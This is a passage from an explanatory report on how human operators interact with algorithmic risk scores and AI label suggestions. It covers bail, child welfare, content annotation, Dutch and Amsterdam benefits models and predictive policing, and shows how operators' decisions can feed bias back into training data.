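Albright's preferred explanation for the recommendation's effect is blame. A judge who releases someone who then commits a crime has made a visible mistake, while nobody can see whether a jailed defendant would have behaved well. In a simplified form of Albright's model, a judge sets money bail when

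P(misconduct if released) × cost of a visible mistake > P(detention if bail is set) × cost of detention.

A lenient recommendation reduces the harm a visible mistake does to a judge's reputation, because the judge can point to the legislature. Suppose the chance of misconduct is 20% if the judge releases the defendant without money bail, and the chance of detention is 50% if the judge sets money bail. If a visible mistake harms the judge by 10 units of reputation and a detention by 3, the expected harm is 2 without money bail and 1.5 with it, so the judge sets money bail. If the recommendation cuts the harm from a mistake to 6, the expected harm without money bail falls to 1.2 and the judge releases the defendant without it. But if voters in another county are less forgiving and the harm from a mistake falls only to 8, the expected harm is 1.6 and the judge there still sets money bail.

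The recommendation affected even the most obvious cases, which is some evidence for this account. Among people charged with minor offences who had no risk factors, the share of decisions without money bail rose from 66% by about 15 percentage points, although judges could have learned little from the label "low risk".

The evidence that blame explains the racial difference is weaker. Albright suggests that judges in racially mixed counties may feel less protected by a recommendation, but the data don't measure how protected they felt. The link between a judge's caseload and response is also no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounts for whether a county is rural, so something else about urban courts may be responsible.

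The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which Albright estimates they already did in about 80% of cases. After adjusting for the remaining cases, the recommendation itself increased lenient decisions by 30–40% for defendants near the cut-off between moderate and high risk. The separate figures for white and Black defendants are not adjusted this way, so they may partly reflect judges hearing the risk level for the first time.

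Risk scores have also influenced sentencing in Virginia. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) found that judges gave longer sentences to defendants with higher scores and shorter ones to those with lower scores. According to Albright, the paper also indicates that judges may be more lenient towards white defendants than towards Black defendants with the same score, and that judges' responses may vary with a defendant's age or socioeconomic status.

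Operators may also accept errors more readily in one direction than the other. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe research on sentencing recommendations in Maryland that contained human mistakes. Judges tended to follow recommendations that were mistakenly lenient for violent offences, but discounted those that were mistakenly harsh. This unevenness matters for fairness if a model errs in different directions for different groups.

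### Child welfare calls in Allegheny County

Evidence from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, is more favourable to operators. Workers on its child welfare hotline decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to "screen in", or send for investigation. In August 2016 the county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which gives most reports a score from 1 to 20. One of its models predicts whether a child will be removed from home, and another predicts whether someone will report the child again. The worker sees the highest score either model gives to any child in the report. If the removal score is 18 or more, the worker needs a supervisor's approval to screen the report out.

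Because of a technical fault, the tool sometimes calculated its scores from wrong information, such as zeros in place of a family's data. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right, but some were far off. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and examined 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction. The fault let them observe how trained workers responded to wrong scores in real cases. It would have been unethical to show workers wrong scores deliberately as an experiment.

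The workers did pay attention to the tool. Before it was introduced, they screened in 58% of reports with a recalculated removal score of 18 or more, and afterwards 71%. But they often did not follow scores that were wrong. They screened in almost 60% of reports whose displayed score was between 11 and 15 but should have been higher, compared with around 30% of other reports in that range. Investigators then accepted more than half of the underestimated cases for services, compared with 15% of the others. This suggests the workers had recognised real need, although acceptance is itself a social worker's judgement.

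Workers were less consistent at spotting scores that were too high, except at the top of the scale. When the tool warned that screening out a report would need approval, they screened in 66% of reports overall. They were more willing to seek approval when the warning was a mistake, but still screened in 57% of those reports.

De-Arteaga and colleagues point to two likely reasons for this resistance. Workers could still listen to the caller and look up the county's records, including correct information that the tool had not used. They had also learned to screen reports before the tool was introduced. It is unclear whether people hired later would do as well.

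This analysis counts a score as "wrong" if it differs from the score the model should have displayed. A worker who finds a family's missing history in the records can correct for the fault. The same check would not expose a model that overrates some families even when all its inputs are accurate, and the analysis would count that model's scores as correct.

The county's data did not show the racial pattern found in Kentucky. After the county adopted the tool, workers screened in a slightly smaller share of Black children and a slightly larger share of white children. For reports with a recalculated removal score of 18 or more, the rates rose for both groups, slightly more for white children. Screening rates for these high-scoring reports did not appear to vary with poverty in the family's neighbourhood. De-Arteaga and colleagues concluded that the tool had not significantly reduced or worsened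 the disparities they examined.

Other researchers compared the workers' decisions with those that the score alone would have produced, and found that the workers reduced the racial disparity. This is consistent with the first result because the baseline is different. For example, if workers alone would screen in Black children 6 percentage points more often than white children, and the score alone would make the gap 18 points, the formula gives a gap of 10 points when the adoption rate is one third for both groups. The workers have then reduced the disparity compared with the score alone, even though the tool has increased it compared with the workers alone.

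The reduction is also weak evidence that workers recognised bias in the tool. In the example, workers would narrow the gap just as much by ignoring two thirds of the disputed scores at random as by correcting unfair ones. A smaller gap is not necessarily fairer, either. Overriding the score spares Black families needless investigations if it overstates their risk because public agencies hold more records on them, but some of the same overrides leave children at risk if the score is accurate. Screening rates alone don't show which happened. The score-only policy is also hypothetical, since the county gave the final decision to its workers.

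### What an override can mean

An override can add information that the model lacks. One Kentucky judge may override a recommendation and cite "flight risk" after hearing that the defendant plans to leave the state, while another may cite it because of a stereotype about the defendant's neighbourhood. In the record, both cases have the same risk level, recommendation and decision, and perhaps the same stated reason. The first judge's override is useful because the model didn't have the defendant's plans as an input, but the log often omits them too.

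Operators sometimes override a recommendation even though they accept the prediction behind it, so not every override comes from extra facts or prejudice. A sentencing judge may agree that a young defendant is likely to reoffend but regard youth as a reason for mercy. De-Arteaga and colleagues make a similar point about the hotline, where predicted risk is considered alongside other factors, such as available resources and recent investigations. A worker can therefore trust a score completely and still have a good reason not to act on it. A judge may also override a recommendation out of fear of the next election.

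Overrides can be biased even when each one has a valid reason, because operators choose when to look for a reason. Suppose a hotline worker receives 100 low scores for each of two groups. The worker finds the first group's scores surprising and checks 40 of those files, but checks only 10 of the second group's. If half the checks reveal a genuine concern, the worker overrides 20 scores in the first group and 5 in the second. Each override is justified, so a supervisor who reviewed them one by one would find nothing wrong. The unfairness comes from the files the worker did not open, which an override log does not list.

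Outcomes might show whether overrides were justified, but they are often missing. For example, no one can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. A difference in override rates between groups doesn't prove prejudice, because the model may make more mistakes for one group, and careful operators would then correct it more often for that group.

Researchers can separate these explanations more easily when they control the cases, because real caseloads rarely contain matched sets of defendants. For their parole experiment, Daish and colleagues gave each criminal history to Black and white, male and female defendants, and drew names and ages at random from real people in each category. The histories were therefore the same across groups and could not justify a lasting difference in parole decisions.

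New York City's bail system assigns cases to judges almost at random. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull used this to estimate the average risk of misconduct by race, including for people whom judges had detained. They attributed two thirds of the gap in release rates between white and Black defendants to the disparate impact of judges' decisions, and the rest to differences in risk. They found evidence of both racial bias and statistical discrimination, in which a decision-maker uses a group's average in place of missing facts about a person.

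Their analysis covered release decisions and did not isolate risk-score overrides. A similar method applied to overrides in a large mid-Atlantic city found that judges who released the same share of defendants had considerably different rates of misconduct among those they released. Some judges therefore seem to use better judgement than others when they override. But the method requires near-random assignment of cases to judges and many decisions per judge, and an ordinary override log may have neither.

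These studies cover only the decision step of the loop, and none observed a model being retrained on decisions it had influenced. Albright chose a period when Kentucky's formula did not change, the work on Virginia measured sentences, and the experiments ended with the participants' answers. Allegheny County's models were trained on reports received between April 2010 and July 2014, two years before any worker saw a score. If the county trained a new removal model on later reports, the workers' decisions could affect its labels, because the model counts only removals that follow an investigation.

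## When operators' decisions are recorded as the truth

Operators often see the model's output before they make their own decision, which is then used as the correct answer when the next model is trained. The output can therefore bias the training labels even when operators are honest and the software works as intended.

An operator's recorded verdict is contaminated if seeing a different model output would have changed it, with the true answer and everything else about the case staying the same. A verdict can be wrong without being contaminated. An investigator who distrusts all large payments will record some wrong verdicts, but the model did not cause those errors if the verdicts would have been the same whatever it had shown. Nobody can test for contamination in a single past case, but researchers can estimate the effect over many cases by showing the output to some operators and withholding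 it from others.

In fraud review, evidence from outside the bank can sometimes expose a wrong verdict. A phone call may settle whether the cardholder made the payment. Cardholders who find a stranger's purchase on their statement will probably report it, so the bank has a good chance of correcting a case that an investigator wrongly cleared. A wrong verdict of "fraud" is easier to miss, because the customer may simply accept a new card, and the bank then keeps a legitimate payment on file as an example of fraud.

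Content moderators have less to check their verdicts against. *The Explanation Makes Sense* (Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues, 2026) describes a division of labour in which AI finds posts that probably break the rules and people interpret them in context. Suppose the model flags friendly insults in a dialect that most moderators don't speak, and they accept the flags. The posts become examples of harassment, and no later event will prove the moderators wrong. A post's author may appeal, but that only produces another judgement, perhaps from someone who can see the first.

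The purpose of AI-assisted annotation is to produce labels. A language model suggests a label for each text, and a person approves or changes it. Developers then use the resulting labels to train or test a model, sometimes the same one that made the suggestions.

### Equal groups, unequal records

Suppose a model screens 1,000 cases from each of two groups, A and B. In each group, 100 cases are truly positive, and the model flags all of them. Its false positive rate is 20% in both groups, so it also wrongly flags 180 of the 900 negative cases in each. Operators accept 30% of the wrong flags in group A and 80% in group B, and otherwise judge correctly. The difference could come from selective adherence, or from two offices that have different habits and happen to serve different groups.

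| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Truly positive cases | 100 | 100 |
| Wrong flags from the model | 180 | 180 |
| Wrong flags that operators accept | 54 | 144 |
| Recorded positives | 154 | 244 |
| True rate | 10% | 10% |
| Recorded rate | 15.4% | 24.4% |

The records now show a large difference between two groups that are in fact the same. What the next model learns from them depends on which features it has. Suppose nothing in the data separates the 100 correct flags in each group from the 180 wrong ones. With accurate labels, the model would learn that 36% of such cases are positive in either group, but from the recorded labels it learns that 55% are positive in group A and 87% in group B. If it flags only cases it scores above 60%, it will flag all 280 of these cases in group B and none in group A.

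Removing group membership and everything correlated with it from the model's inputs would not correct the labels. The model would learn the combined figure, 71%, and flag all 560 cases. It would treat the two groups equally, but members of group A would now suffer from mistakes that operators made mostly about group B.

Testing would not reveal the problem if the test cases came from the same records. Developers usually set aside some of their data for testing, so the test also treats the operators' verdicts as correct. A model that reproduced every verdict would score 100%, although it would wrongly mark 6% of the negative cases in group A and 16% in group B as positive. A model that classified every case correctly would score lower, because it would appear to miss 54 of the 154 positives in group A and 144 of the 244 in group B. Developers who compared the two would choose the first. With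 ten times as many records, they would only measure the false difference between the groups more precisely.

A fairness audit that relied on the operators' verdicts could wrongly conclude that the original model was harder on group A. According to those verdicts, the model made 126 wrong flags in group A and 36 in group B, which gives apparent false positive rates of 14.9% and 4.8%. The true rate is 20% in both groups. Group B's rate looks low only because operators accepted so many of the wrong flags against it.

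### Annotators who see a suggestion

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured how much a language model's suggestions change people's labels. They hired 410 online workers, who made more than 7,000 annotations of excerpts from community conversations in New York and Boston. The main task used 20 labels, such as "mistrust or skepticism", and 200 excerpts about health and Covid-19 vaccination. Five people judged each excerpt, and a label counted as correct if at least three chose it. Some workers saw no suggestions. Others saw GPT-4's suggestions as plain text, as text that named AI as the source, or as labels already highlighted on the form.

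A majority of workers chose 40% of the labels GPT-4 had suggested when they worked unaided, and between 81% and 87%, depending on the display, when they could see the suggestions. Telling workers that the suggestions came from AI therefore did little to reduce the suggestions' influence.

The researchers then graded GPT-4 against both sets of human labels. They used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a model's labels that are correct with the share of correct labels that it finds. GPT-4 averaged 0.47 against the labels from unaided workers and 0.79 against those from workers who had seen its suggestions as plain text. GPT-4's answers were identical in both tests, so the score rose only because the human labels differed. For a label about trust and relationships with community organisations, the score rose from 0.28 to 0.82.

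The score of a second model, Llama 3.1, rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when the researchers repeated the test with Llama's suggestions. Llama's labels also agreed more with GPT-4's (0.62) than with the unaided workers'. Labels influenced by one language model may therefore inflate another model's score too.

The suggestions also changed what the conversations seemed to be about. Unaided workers labeled 4 of the 200 excerpts as "basing decisions on data", making it the rarest personal motivation for vaccination. When workers saw GPT-4's suggestions as plain text, they applied the label to 19 excerpts, and it tied for second most common. A health department that planned a campaign from the assisted labels might put more statistics on its posters than the residents' own words justified.

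Common quality checks would not have revealed the problem. Workers who saw suggestions were generally more confident in their answers and failed simple comprehension questions about as often as those who didn't. The share of GPT-4's suggestions that all five workers endorsed rose from 8% to 38% when the form highlighted them in advance, and researchers normally treat such agreement as a sign of reliable labels. Workers also took longer with GPT-4's suggestions, averaging 66 to 79 seconds per excerpt compared with 54 seconds without suggestions, although they also had to rate the suggestions.

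Confidence was similarly uninformative in the experiment by Wang and colleagues. In it, 124 people classified political news articles as left, centre or right before and after seeing GPT-4's label and explanation. Their confidence rose whether or not GPT-4's label matched the reference rating, which described the publisher and not the individual article. The odds of changing an answer were about three times as high with detailed explanations as with brief ones.

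The comparison shows that GPT-4's suggestions changed the labels, and that a developer who tested GPT-4 on the assisted labels would get much higher F1 scores even though the model performed no better. The higher scores don't prove that the assisted labels were worse. Schroeder and colleagues deliberately chose an ambiguous task, on which unaided workers often disagreed, and GPT-4's suggestions may have included themes that people had overlooked. Specialists might also resist the suggestions more than online workers did. The researchers trained no new model on the labels and did not look for unfair treatment of any social group, so the experiment demonstrates contamination but not emergent bias.

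### The Dutch childcare benefits model

In public benefits, the operators are officials whose decisions affect people's income. The best-known case is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that nearly 35,000 parents were wrongly accused of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The government resigned over it in 2021. A risk model was only one part of the scandal, but critics have described that model as a feedback loop. Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) blames a self-learning mechanism for a "discriminatory loop" that flagged non-Dutch nationals more often.

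A month after Amnesty's accusation, the responsible state secretary explained the model to the lower house of parliament in *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (Tweede Kamer, 2021). The benefits office had used it from April 2013 to November 2019 to choose which applications for childcare and rent benefits its staff should check by hand. Every month the model gave each pending application a score between 0 and 1. More than 90% scored below 0.2, and staff checked as many of the highest-scoring applications as they had time for.

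Members of a supervision team, who knew neither the score nor the reason for the selection, checked these applications against the legal requirements. If something seemed wrong, they asked the applicant for documents. When the applicant didn't send them, or the office failed to file them properly, the office wrongly corrected the benefit. According to a second letter, Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2022), the rules allowed staff to stop a childcare benefit and reclaim the money because information was missing or a parent had not paid a small part of the required contribution.

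The Tweede Kamer letter of 2021 documents that the verdicts did train later versions of the model, a link missing from most accounts of operators and algorithms. The first version learned mainly from applications that staff had checked by hand before the model existed. The office later added applications that staff had reviewed after the model selected them, along with some chosen at random. Each update recalculated the weight of each indicator.

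It does not establish that the model's outputs changed the verdicts. Reviewers who don't know a score can't follow it, although they may treat any file that reaches them as suspicious. The model could still do harm by selecting people for a review in which a lost document might count against them. Neither letter gives the number of wrongful corrections that became examples of "incorrect" applications, or compares that number for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. Without those figures, nobody can calculate how much false suspicion the model learned from its reviewers.

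Some officials may also have seen the scores. The 2022 Tweede Kamer letter corrects an earlier assurance to parliament and acknowledges that the office added scores to a screening team's files, and that this team could pass the information on to fraud teams and some other reviewers. No documentation shows whether those teams' verdicts became training examples.

The reviewers' findings seem to have corrected the model's use of nationality over time, rather than making it steadily worse. Lacking Dutch nationality raised an applicant's score, and in 2020 the Dutch data protection authority ruled that this use of nationality was discriminatory. But the indicator's influence had fallen over the years because the model received more and more examples of correct applications from non-Dutch people. The office removed the indicator from the childcare model in October 2018 and from the rent model after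 April 2019.

However, giving nationality less weight doesn't guarantee a smaller effect on foreigners. The model also used the age of a person's citizen service number, which the office's documents describe as a way to tell how long someone had lived in the Netherlands. An analysis of about 79,000 people whom staff reviewed between 2014 and 2019 found that single people, people with low incomes and people without Dutch nationality were overrepresented compared with everyone who received the benefits. That comparison doesn't show which flags were wrong. The state secretary attributed part of the pattern to people with low incomes receiving the largest benefits, but conceded that bias in the model or its use could not be ruled out.

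The documents therefore confirm the retraining that Amnesty International criticised, but they do not show whether it made discrimination worse. Officials were wary of the old verdicts, so they left them out of the successor they designed in 2020. The new system used fixed indicators, such as a rent that changes three times in quick succession, and showed reviewers why it had selected a file.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

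Amsterdam tried to avoid such problems with Smart Check, a model meant to take over the first screening of welfare applications from caseworkers. It had no direct access to gender, nationality or age. It learned from 3,400 past investigations to predict whether an application was worth investigating. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the city admitted that the label "worth investigating" was open to subjective interpretation. More than half of the training cases had a positive label, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients in practice.

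These first labels could reflect caseworkers' prejudices but not Smart Check's influence, since the model didn't exist yet. The city then ran the model on applications from 2021 and 2022 and had experts reinvestigate the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. According to the experts' verdicts, the model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. In response, the city gave less weight in the training data to non-Western applicants whose applications deserved investigation and more to those whose applications did not. The experts' verdicts thus influenced the next version through the engineers' choice of weights, though neither published account of the project mentions the city adding those verdicts to the training data as new labels.

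The city piloted the revised model with real applicants in 2023. According to the city's entry in a government database, Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, one enforcement employee checked whether a flagged application deserved investigation, a second investigated it, and someone from the income department made the final decision. Unlike the national benefits reviewers, they worked with the model's label, and the software could show which data had led to it. The city also gave staff instructions and training on automation bias.

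Nearly 1,600 applications went through the model. It flagged more people than the city had hoped, and it was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. The bias had also reversed direction, with women 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants now more likely than non-Dutch applicants. The city ended the experiment in November 2023, and there is no record of it training another model on the pilot's verdicts, so Smart Check is not a documented case of the full loop.

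The verdicts still mattered, because the city used them to judge the model. A flag counted as wrong only if staff rejected it, and staff knew the model's result. In the two-group example, accepting wrong flags against group B more readily made the model seem to favor that group. If Amsterdam's staff accepted flags against non-Dutch applicants more readily, the same effect would make the model appear biased against Dutch applicants. This is only one possible explanation, since the reweighting may have overcorrected, or the applicants may have differed from those in the earlier test.

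Judgments from people who had not seen the label would help decide between these explanations, but it is unclear whether any exist. Pulitzer Center says a human reviewed each application alongside the model during the pilot, while Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the old process, leaving nothing to compare it with.

### When expert review cleans the data

Expert review, which organisations often cite in defence of their labels, usually removes errors but can also introduce a new bias. In the two-group example, if a bank or benefits office recorded every flag as a confirmed case, each group would have 180 false positives on file. Operators reduce this to 54 in group A and 144 in group B. The labels become more accurate for both groups, but group B now has more false positives than group A.

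Independent evidence reduces both problems. Suppose phone calls or official records settle a share e of the wrong flags in each group, and operators accept 30% and 80% of the rest as before. The gap in recorded positives is then

180 × (1 − e) × (0.8 − 0.3) = 90(1 − e).

If the evidence settles half the wrong flags, the gap falls from 90 cases to 45, and if it settles all of them, the gap disappears. But the evidence has to be available for both groups. If staff can settle 90% of the wrong flags in group A but only 50% in group B, perhaps because none of them speaks the customers' language, about 5 false positives remain in group A and 72 in group B. The evidence must also be independent of the review. In the Dutch childcare case, a missing document could mean that the applicant had no proof or that the office had lost the document.

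Blind review, in which the expert decides without seeing the model's output, prevents the output from influencing the verdict but doesn't remove the expert's own prejudices. Amsterdam's caseworkers tended to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals before any model advised them. Hiding the score may also not be enough if the model flagged every case in the queue. Reviewers can guess the model's output unless the queue also contains randomly chosen cases that they can't distinguish from the flagged ones. The Dutch office did review some random cases, but it is unclear from the letters whether reviewers could recognise them.

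Expert reviewers offer weaker protection when they can see the model's output and have no outside evidence, as the mammography experiment with radiologists showed. A majority vote can widen the gap between groups when every reviewer sees the same flag. Suppose five reviewers decide separately, each accepting wrong flags at the earlier rates of 30% in group A and 80% in group B. A majority will then accept about 16% of the wrong flags in group A and 94% in group B. Recorded positives will be about 129 in group A and 270 in group B, so the gap between two identical groups will grow from 90 cases to about 140.

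## When outcomes are seen only where operators act

Operators also decide which cases get a label. No one learns whether a refused loan applicant would have repaid, a detained defendant cannot miss a court date, and a patient whom no doctor tests has no test result. Such records have selective labels, meaning they show outcomes only for the cases operators chose to act on. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) points out that these cases are not a random sample of the population, because earlier human decisions selected them.

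How much these gaps bias the next model depends on why operators left them. Suppose 100 loan applicants in each of two groups get the same passing score, and 20 in each group would default. Loan officers trust the score for the first group and lend to all 100, so the recorded default rate is 20%. They distrust it for the second group and lend only to the 50 who make a good impression at an interview. If the impression doesn't predict repayment, about 10 of those 50 default, and the recorded rate is still about 20%, though from half as much data. If it does, perhaps only 5 default. The next model, which has no data on the interviews, then learns a default rate of 10% for the second group and underestimates its risk because the officers were stricter with that group.

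The harm lasts longer when loan officers refuse everyone in a category, such as all applicants from one district. None of those applicants gets a loan to repay, so retraining cannot correct a mistaken belief about the district.

### Comparing lenient and strict judges

Selective labels also make it hard to test whether a model would choose better than the operators, since outcomes are missing for everyone a judge detained. Lakkaraju and colleagues address this problem with a method called contraction, which relies on some judges releasing more people than others. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) also credits this line of work to Kleinberg and colleagues, who compared an algorithm with New York City's bail judges.

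Suppose a court assigns cases to judges at random. Out of every 100 defendants, a lenient judge releases 90, of whom 18 miss their court date. A strict judge releases 60, of whom 9 miss theirs. To test the model at the strict judge's release rate, researchers take the lenient judge's 90, whose outcomes they know, and have the model pick the 30 riskiest for detention. If those 30 include 12 of the 18 who missed court, the remaining 60 include the other 6. The model then matches the strict judge's release rate with 6 missed court dates instead of 9.

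This comparison is fair only if the two judges see similar defendants, so defendants must be assigned to judges randomly or nearly randomly. Researchers can also only remove people from the lenient judge's releases, since they cannot add anyone that judge detained. The 6 failures therefore result from a joint policy, in which the judge detained 10 people and the model 30. If the judge chose those 10 because of something missing from the data, such as a threat made in court, the model gets credit for the judge's insight. This problem shrinks as the lenient judge releases more people.

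If even the most lenient judges detain every defendant of a certain kind, comparing judges cannot supply the missing outcomes. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* proposes adding labels based on what experts consistently decide, when there is reason to think that their consistency comes from expertise. But experts who share a prejudice may also decide consistently, and this method would turn their prejudice into labels. One reason for caution is Ashesh Rambachan's estimate that at least 20% of New York's judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct, which Courthouse News reported in *can algorithms help judges make decisions*.

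Researchers are still working on the problem. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025), a commentary on newer statistical methods, describes the same core difficulty: the data for judging a new system come from the decision process the system is supposed to improve.

### Drug crime in Oakland

Police departments also see some crimes only where they act. A victim can report a burglary even if no patrol is nearby, but drug possession often has no victim to report it, so it may enter the record only if an officer finds it. Predictive policing software bases its patrol suggestions on such records.

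Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, tested what this could do in Oakland, California. They used an algorithm published by PredPol, a large vendor, which predicts the next day's crime in each square of a city grid from the type, place and time of past crimes. The algorithm adapts an earthquake model in which each event temporarily raises the chance of another nearby. They applied it to police records of drug crime and counted how often it would have marked each square for extra patrols during 2011.

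For comparison, they estimated where drug users lived by combining a national health survey with a synthetic population that matched Oakland's demographics. Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city and about equally common among racial groups. But drug arrests were about 200 times as frequent in two largely non-white, low-income areas as elsewhere. The algorithm mostly marked places that were already overrepresented in the records. It would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate.

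This disparity is inherited bias, since it came from records made before the software's first prediction. Lum and Isaac tested feedback in a separate simulation. Each time the algorithm sent patrols to a square, the simulation increased the crimes observed there by 20% and added the extra crimes to the data for later predictions. The gap between the predicted crime rate in targeted squares and the rate elsewhere kept growing.

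The 20% was an assumption, and no officer used the algorithm's output to decide where to patrol. The Markup (2021) notes that the study used none of PredPol's actual predictions, and that independent reviews are rare because vendors have not released their raw data. Lum replied to other objections in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*. Critics objected that PredPol doesn't predict drug crime. Lum answered that the study chose drug crime because health surveys offer an independent measure of drug use, and that the argument applies to any model trained on uncorrected police records. Critics also objected that people don't always take drugs at home. Lum responded that about 65% of the recorded incidents concerned possession rather than dealing, and that the feedback result would hold even if the map of drug use were wrong.

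That last reply is correct, but it also shows that the feedback result depends little on Oakland. Once patrols find extra crime and the software counts it, predictions for the patrolled places must rise. The size of the increase depends on how much extra crime officers actually find, which the simulation could not measure.

### Patrols as draws from an urn

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, reduced the problem to its simplest form. One officer covers two areas, A and B. An urn represents the crime record, with a red ball for each recorded crime in A and a black ball for each one in B. Every day follows the same steps:

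1. The software draws a ball at random, and the officer patrols the area of that colour. An area with 60% of the records therefore gets 60% of the patrols on average.
2. The officer finds a crime with a probability equal to the area's true crime rate, λ.
3. The drawn ball goes back into the urn. If the officer found a crime, another ball of the same colour goes in too.

The area without a patrol adds nothing to the record that day, whatever happened there.

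If both areas have the same crime rate, the long-run share of red balls is a random draw from a beta distribution set by the starting numbers of red and black balls. With 60 red and 40 black balls, A's long-run share of patrols averages 60% and will probably fall between 50% and 70%. On average, the loop neither enlarges nor corrects the initial imbalance, even after thousands of patrols. If the officer had chosen between the areas by coin toss each morning, the discoveries would have shown that their crime rates were equal.

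When the crime rates differ, the loop can run away. With n_A red and n_B black balls, the chance that the next new ball is red is

n_A λ_A / (n_A λ_A + n_B λ_B).

Suppose the urn starts with equal numbers for A and B, and the crime rates are 10% in A and 11% in B. At first B supplies 52.4% of new records, which is its share of the crime. But when B makes up 52.4% of the urn, it gets 52.4% of the patrols, and its share of new records rises to 54.8%. B's higher crime rate now counts twice, because it affects both where the officer goes and what the officer finds. Ensign and colleagues prove that the officer eventually patrols only B.

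The runaway can take a very long time. If the urn starts with 50 balls of each colour and there is no random variation, B needs about 7,000 new discoveries to reach even 60% of the patrols. At one patrol a day, that would take more than 180 years. The runaway is faster when crime rates differ more, or when the software uses only recent data, which gives each new discovery more weight. In a simulation with Oakland's estimated rates of drug use, Ensign and colleagues gave every ball a 1% chance of disappearing each day. Over 1,000 simulated days, the patrols converged on the busier area.

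Crimes that residents report weaken the loop because they reach the record without a patrol. Suppose the software gives reports and discoveries equal weight, and both reflect the true crime rates. If x is A's share of patrols, A's new records are proportional to λ_A(1 + x), where the 1 represents reports and the x discoveries. B's are proportional to λ_B(2 − x). The loop settles when A's share of new records equals its share of patrols:

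x = λ_A(1 + x) / [λ_A(1 + x) + λ_B(2 − x)].

With crime rates of 10% and 11%, B ends up with 53.6% of the patrols instead of all of them. This is close to its true share of 52.4% but too high, because using discoveries still counts the difference in crime twice. The error would disappear only if discoveries were ignored altogether or the crime rates were equal.

Ensign and colleagues' correction discards some of the crimes that officers find. After an officer finds a crime, the software draws a second ball and adds the new record only if that ball has the other colour. If A gets 90% of the patrols, the software discards 90% of the crimes found in A and 10% of those found in B. New records for A are then proportional to 0.9 × 0.1 × λ_A and those for B to 0.1 × 0.9 × λ_B, so the patrol shares cancel out and only the crime rates remain. Survey statisticians similarly give less weight to people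 who were more likely to be sampled. The software keeps all reports, since they don't depend on where the officer went.

The table shows the share of patrols sent to the Oakland area with the most recorded drug crime, first when it is paired with the area with the second most and then when it is paired with a randomly chosen area.

| Share of patrols for the busiest area | Paired with the second-busiest area | Paired with a random area |
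|---|---|---|
| In proportion to estimated drug crime | 56.7% | 61.0% |
| Discoveries only | 100% | 100% |
| Discoveries and reports, equally weighted | About 60% | About 66% |
| With the correction | About 57% | About 61% |

PredPol's algorithm also improved when the researchers filtered its input data in the same way. In 300 simulated runs of a year each, its predictions had fluctuated wildly without approaching the true ratio. After filtering, they were still noisy but fluctuated around that ratio.

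All of this assumes that officers find crime at its true rate wherever they go. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that reporting and discovery vary between places and types of crime, and that their correction might then fail. How officers read the map could cause some of this variation. Suppose two areas have the same crime rate, but officers search more people in the one the map marks as dangerous, and so find crime on 13% of patrols there and 10% in the other. The correction cancels the difference in patrols but not the difference in searching, so the software attributes about 57% of the crime to the marked area. This would be emergent bias through operators, and checking where the patrols went would not reveal it.

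### Chicago's list

In Chicago, police officers had to interpret predictions about people rather than places. The Strategic Subject List began in 2013 as a list of 426 people whom the police department believed to be at high risk from gun violence. Its first version estimated a person's risk of being killed from only two inputs. The first was how many people arrested with that person later became homicide victims. The second was how many later victims had been arrested with any of those arrested with the person. *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) evaluated the pilot for the RAND Corporation, a research organisation.

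The department passed the list to its district commanders and told them to tailor their response, with little practical direction. The researchers attended 48 presentations at which commanders accounted for their work, and the list never came up in more than two thirds of them. In interviews, commanders from 10 of the 22 districts said they told officers to make contact with listed people they noticed, especially any who were acting suspiciously. Commanders from 7 other districts assigned officers to visit people on the list.

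Chicago had refused to choose the listed people at random, so Saunders and colleagues compared them with similar former arrestees who were not on the list. Over the following year, listed people were no less likely to be shot or killed. They were about 50% more likely to have at least one recorded police contact and 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting.

The arrest result rests on very few people, 9 on the list and 5 in the matched group. The additional police contact did not explain it. The department's explanation was that officers looked at people on the list as possible suspects after a shooting. If so, they read a warning that someone might be killed as a reason to suspect that person of shooting others. Listed people may also have committed more shootings, although the researchers found little sign of this. The records gave the date of the shooting for only 5 of the 9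 arrests, so the researchers could not settle the question.

Police leaders disputed that the list led to arrests. According to Chicago magazine, the superintendent said the department did not use it to target people for arrest. KSL's *Chicago police end effort to predict gun offenders, victims*, a news report, says the department did use the scores to pick people for targeted busts.

Later versions produced more scores and made them available to more officers, which created more chances to misread them. Each score predicted whether someone would become a "party to violence", as either a victim or an offender. According to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020), anyone arrested in the previous four years received a score, even if only for minor offences, but a gunshot victim who had never been arrested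 did not. By July 2018 nearly 400,000 people had a score, and all police staff could look it up. The department's records identified 16.3% of scored people as gang members, but one district commander put the figure at about 95%, and a district intelligence officer thought all of them were.

These misreadings could affect later scores because the model's inputs included arrests, whether or not they led to a conviction. From March 2015, officers also referred to the scores in arrest reports. If an officer arrested someone partly because of a high score, the arrest could raise that person's score at the next calculation.

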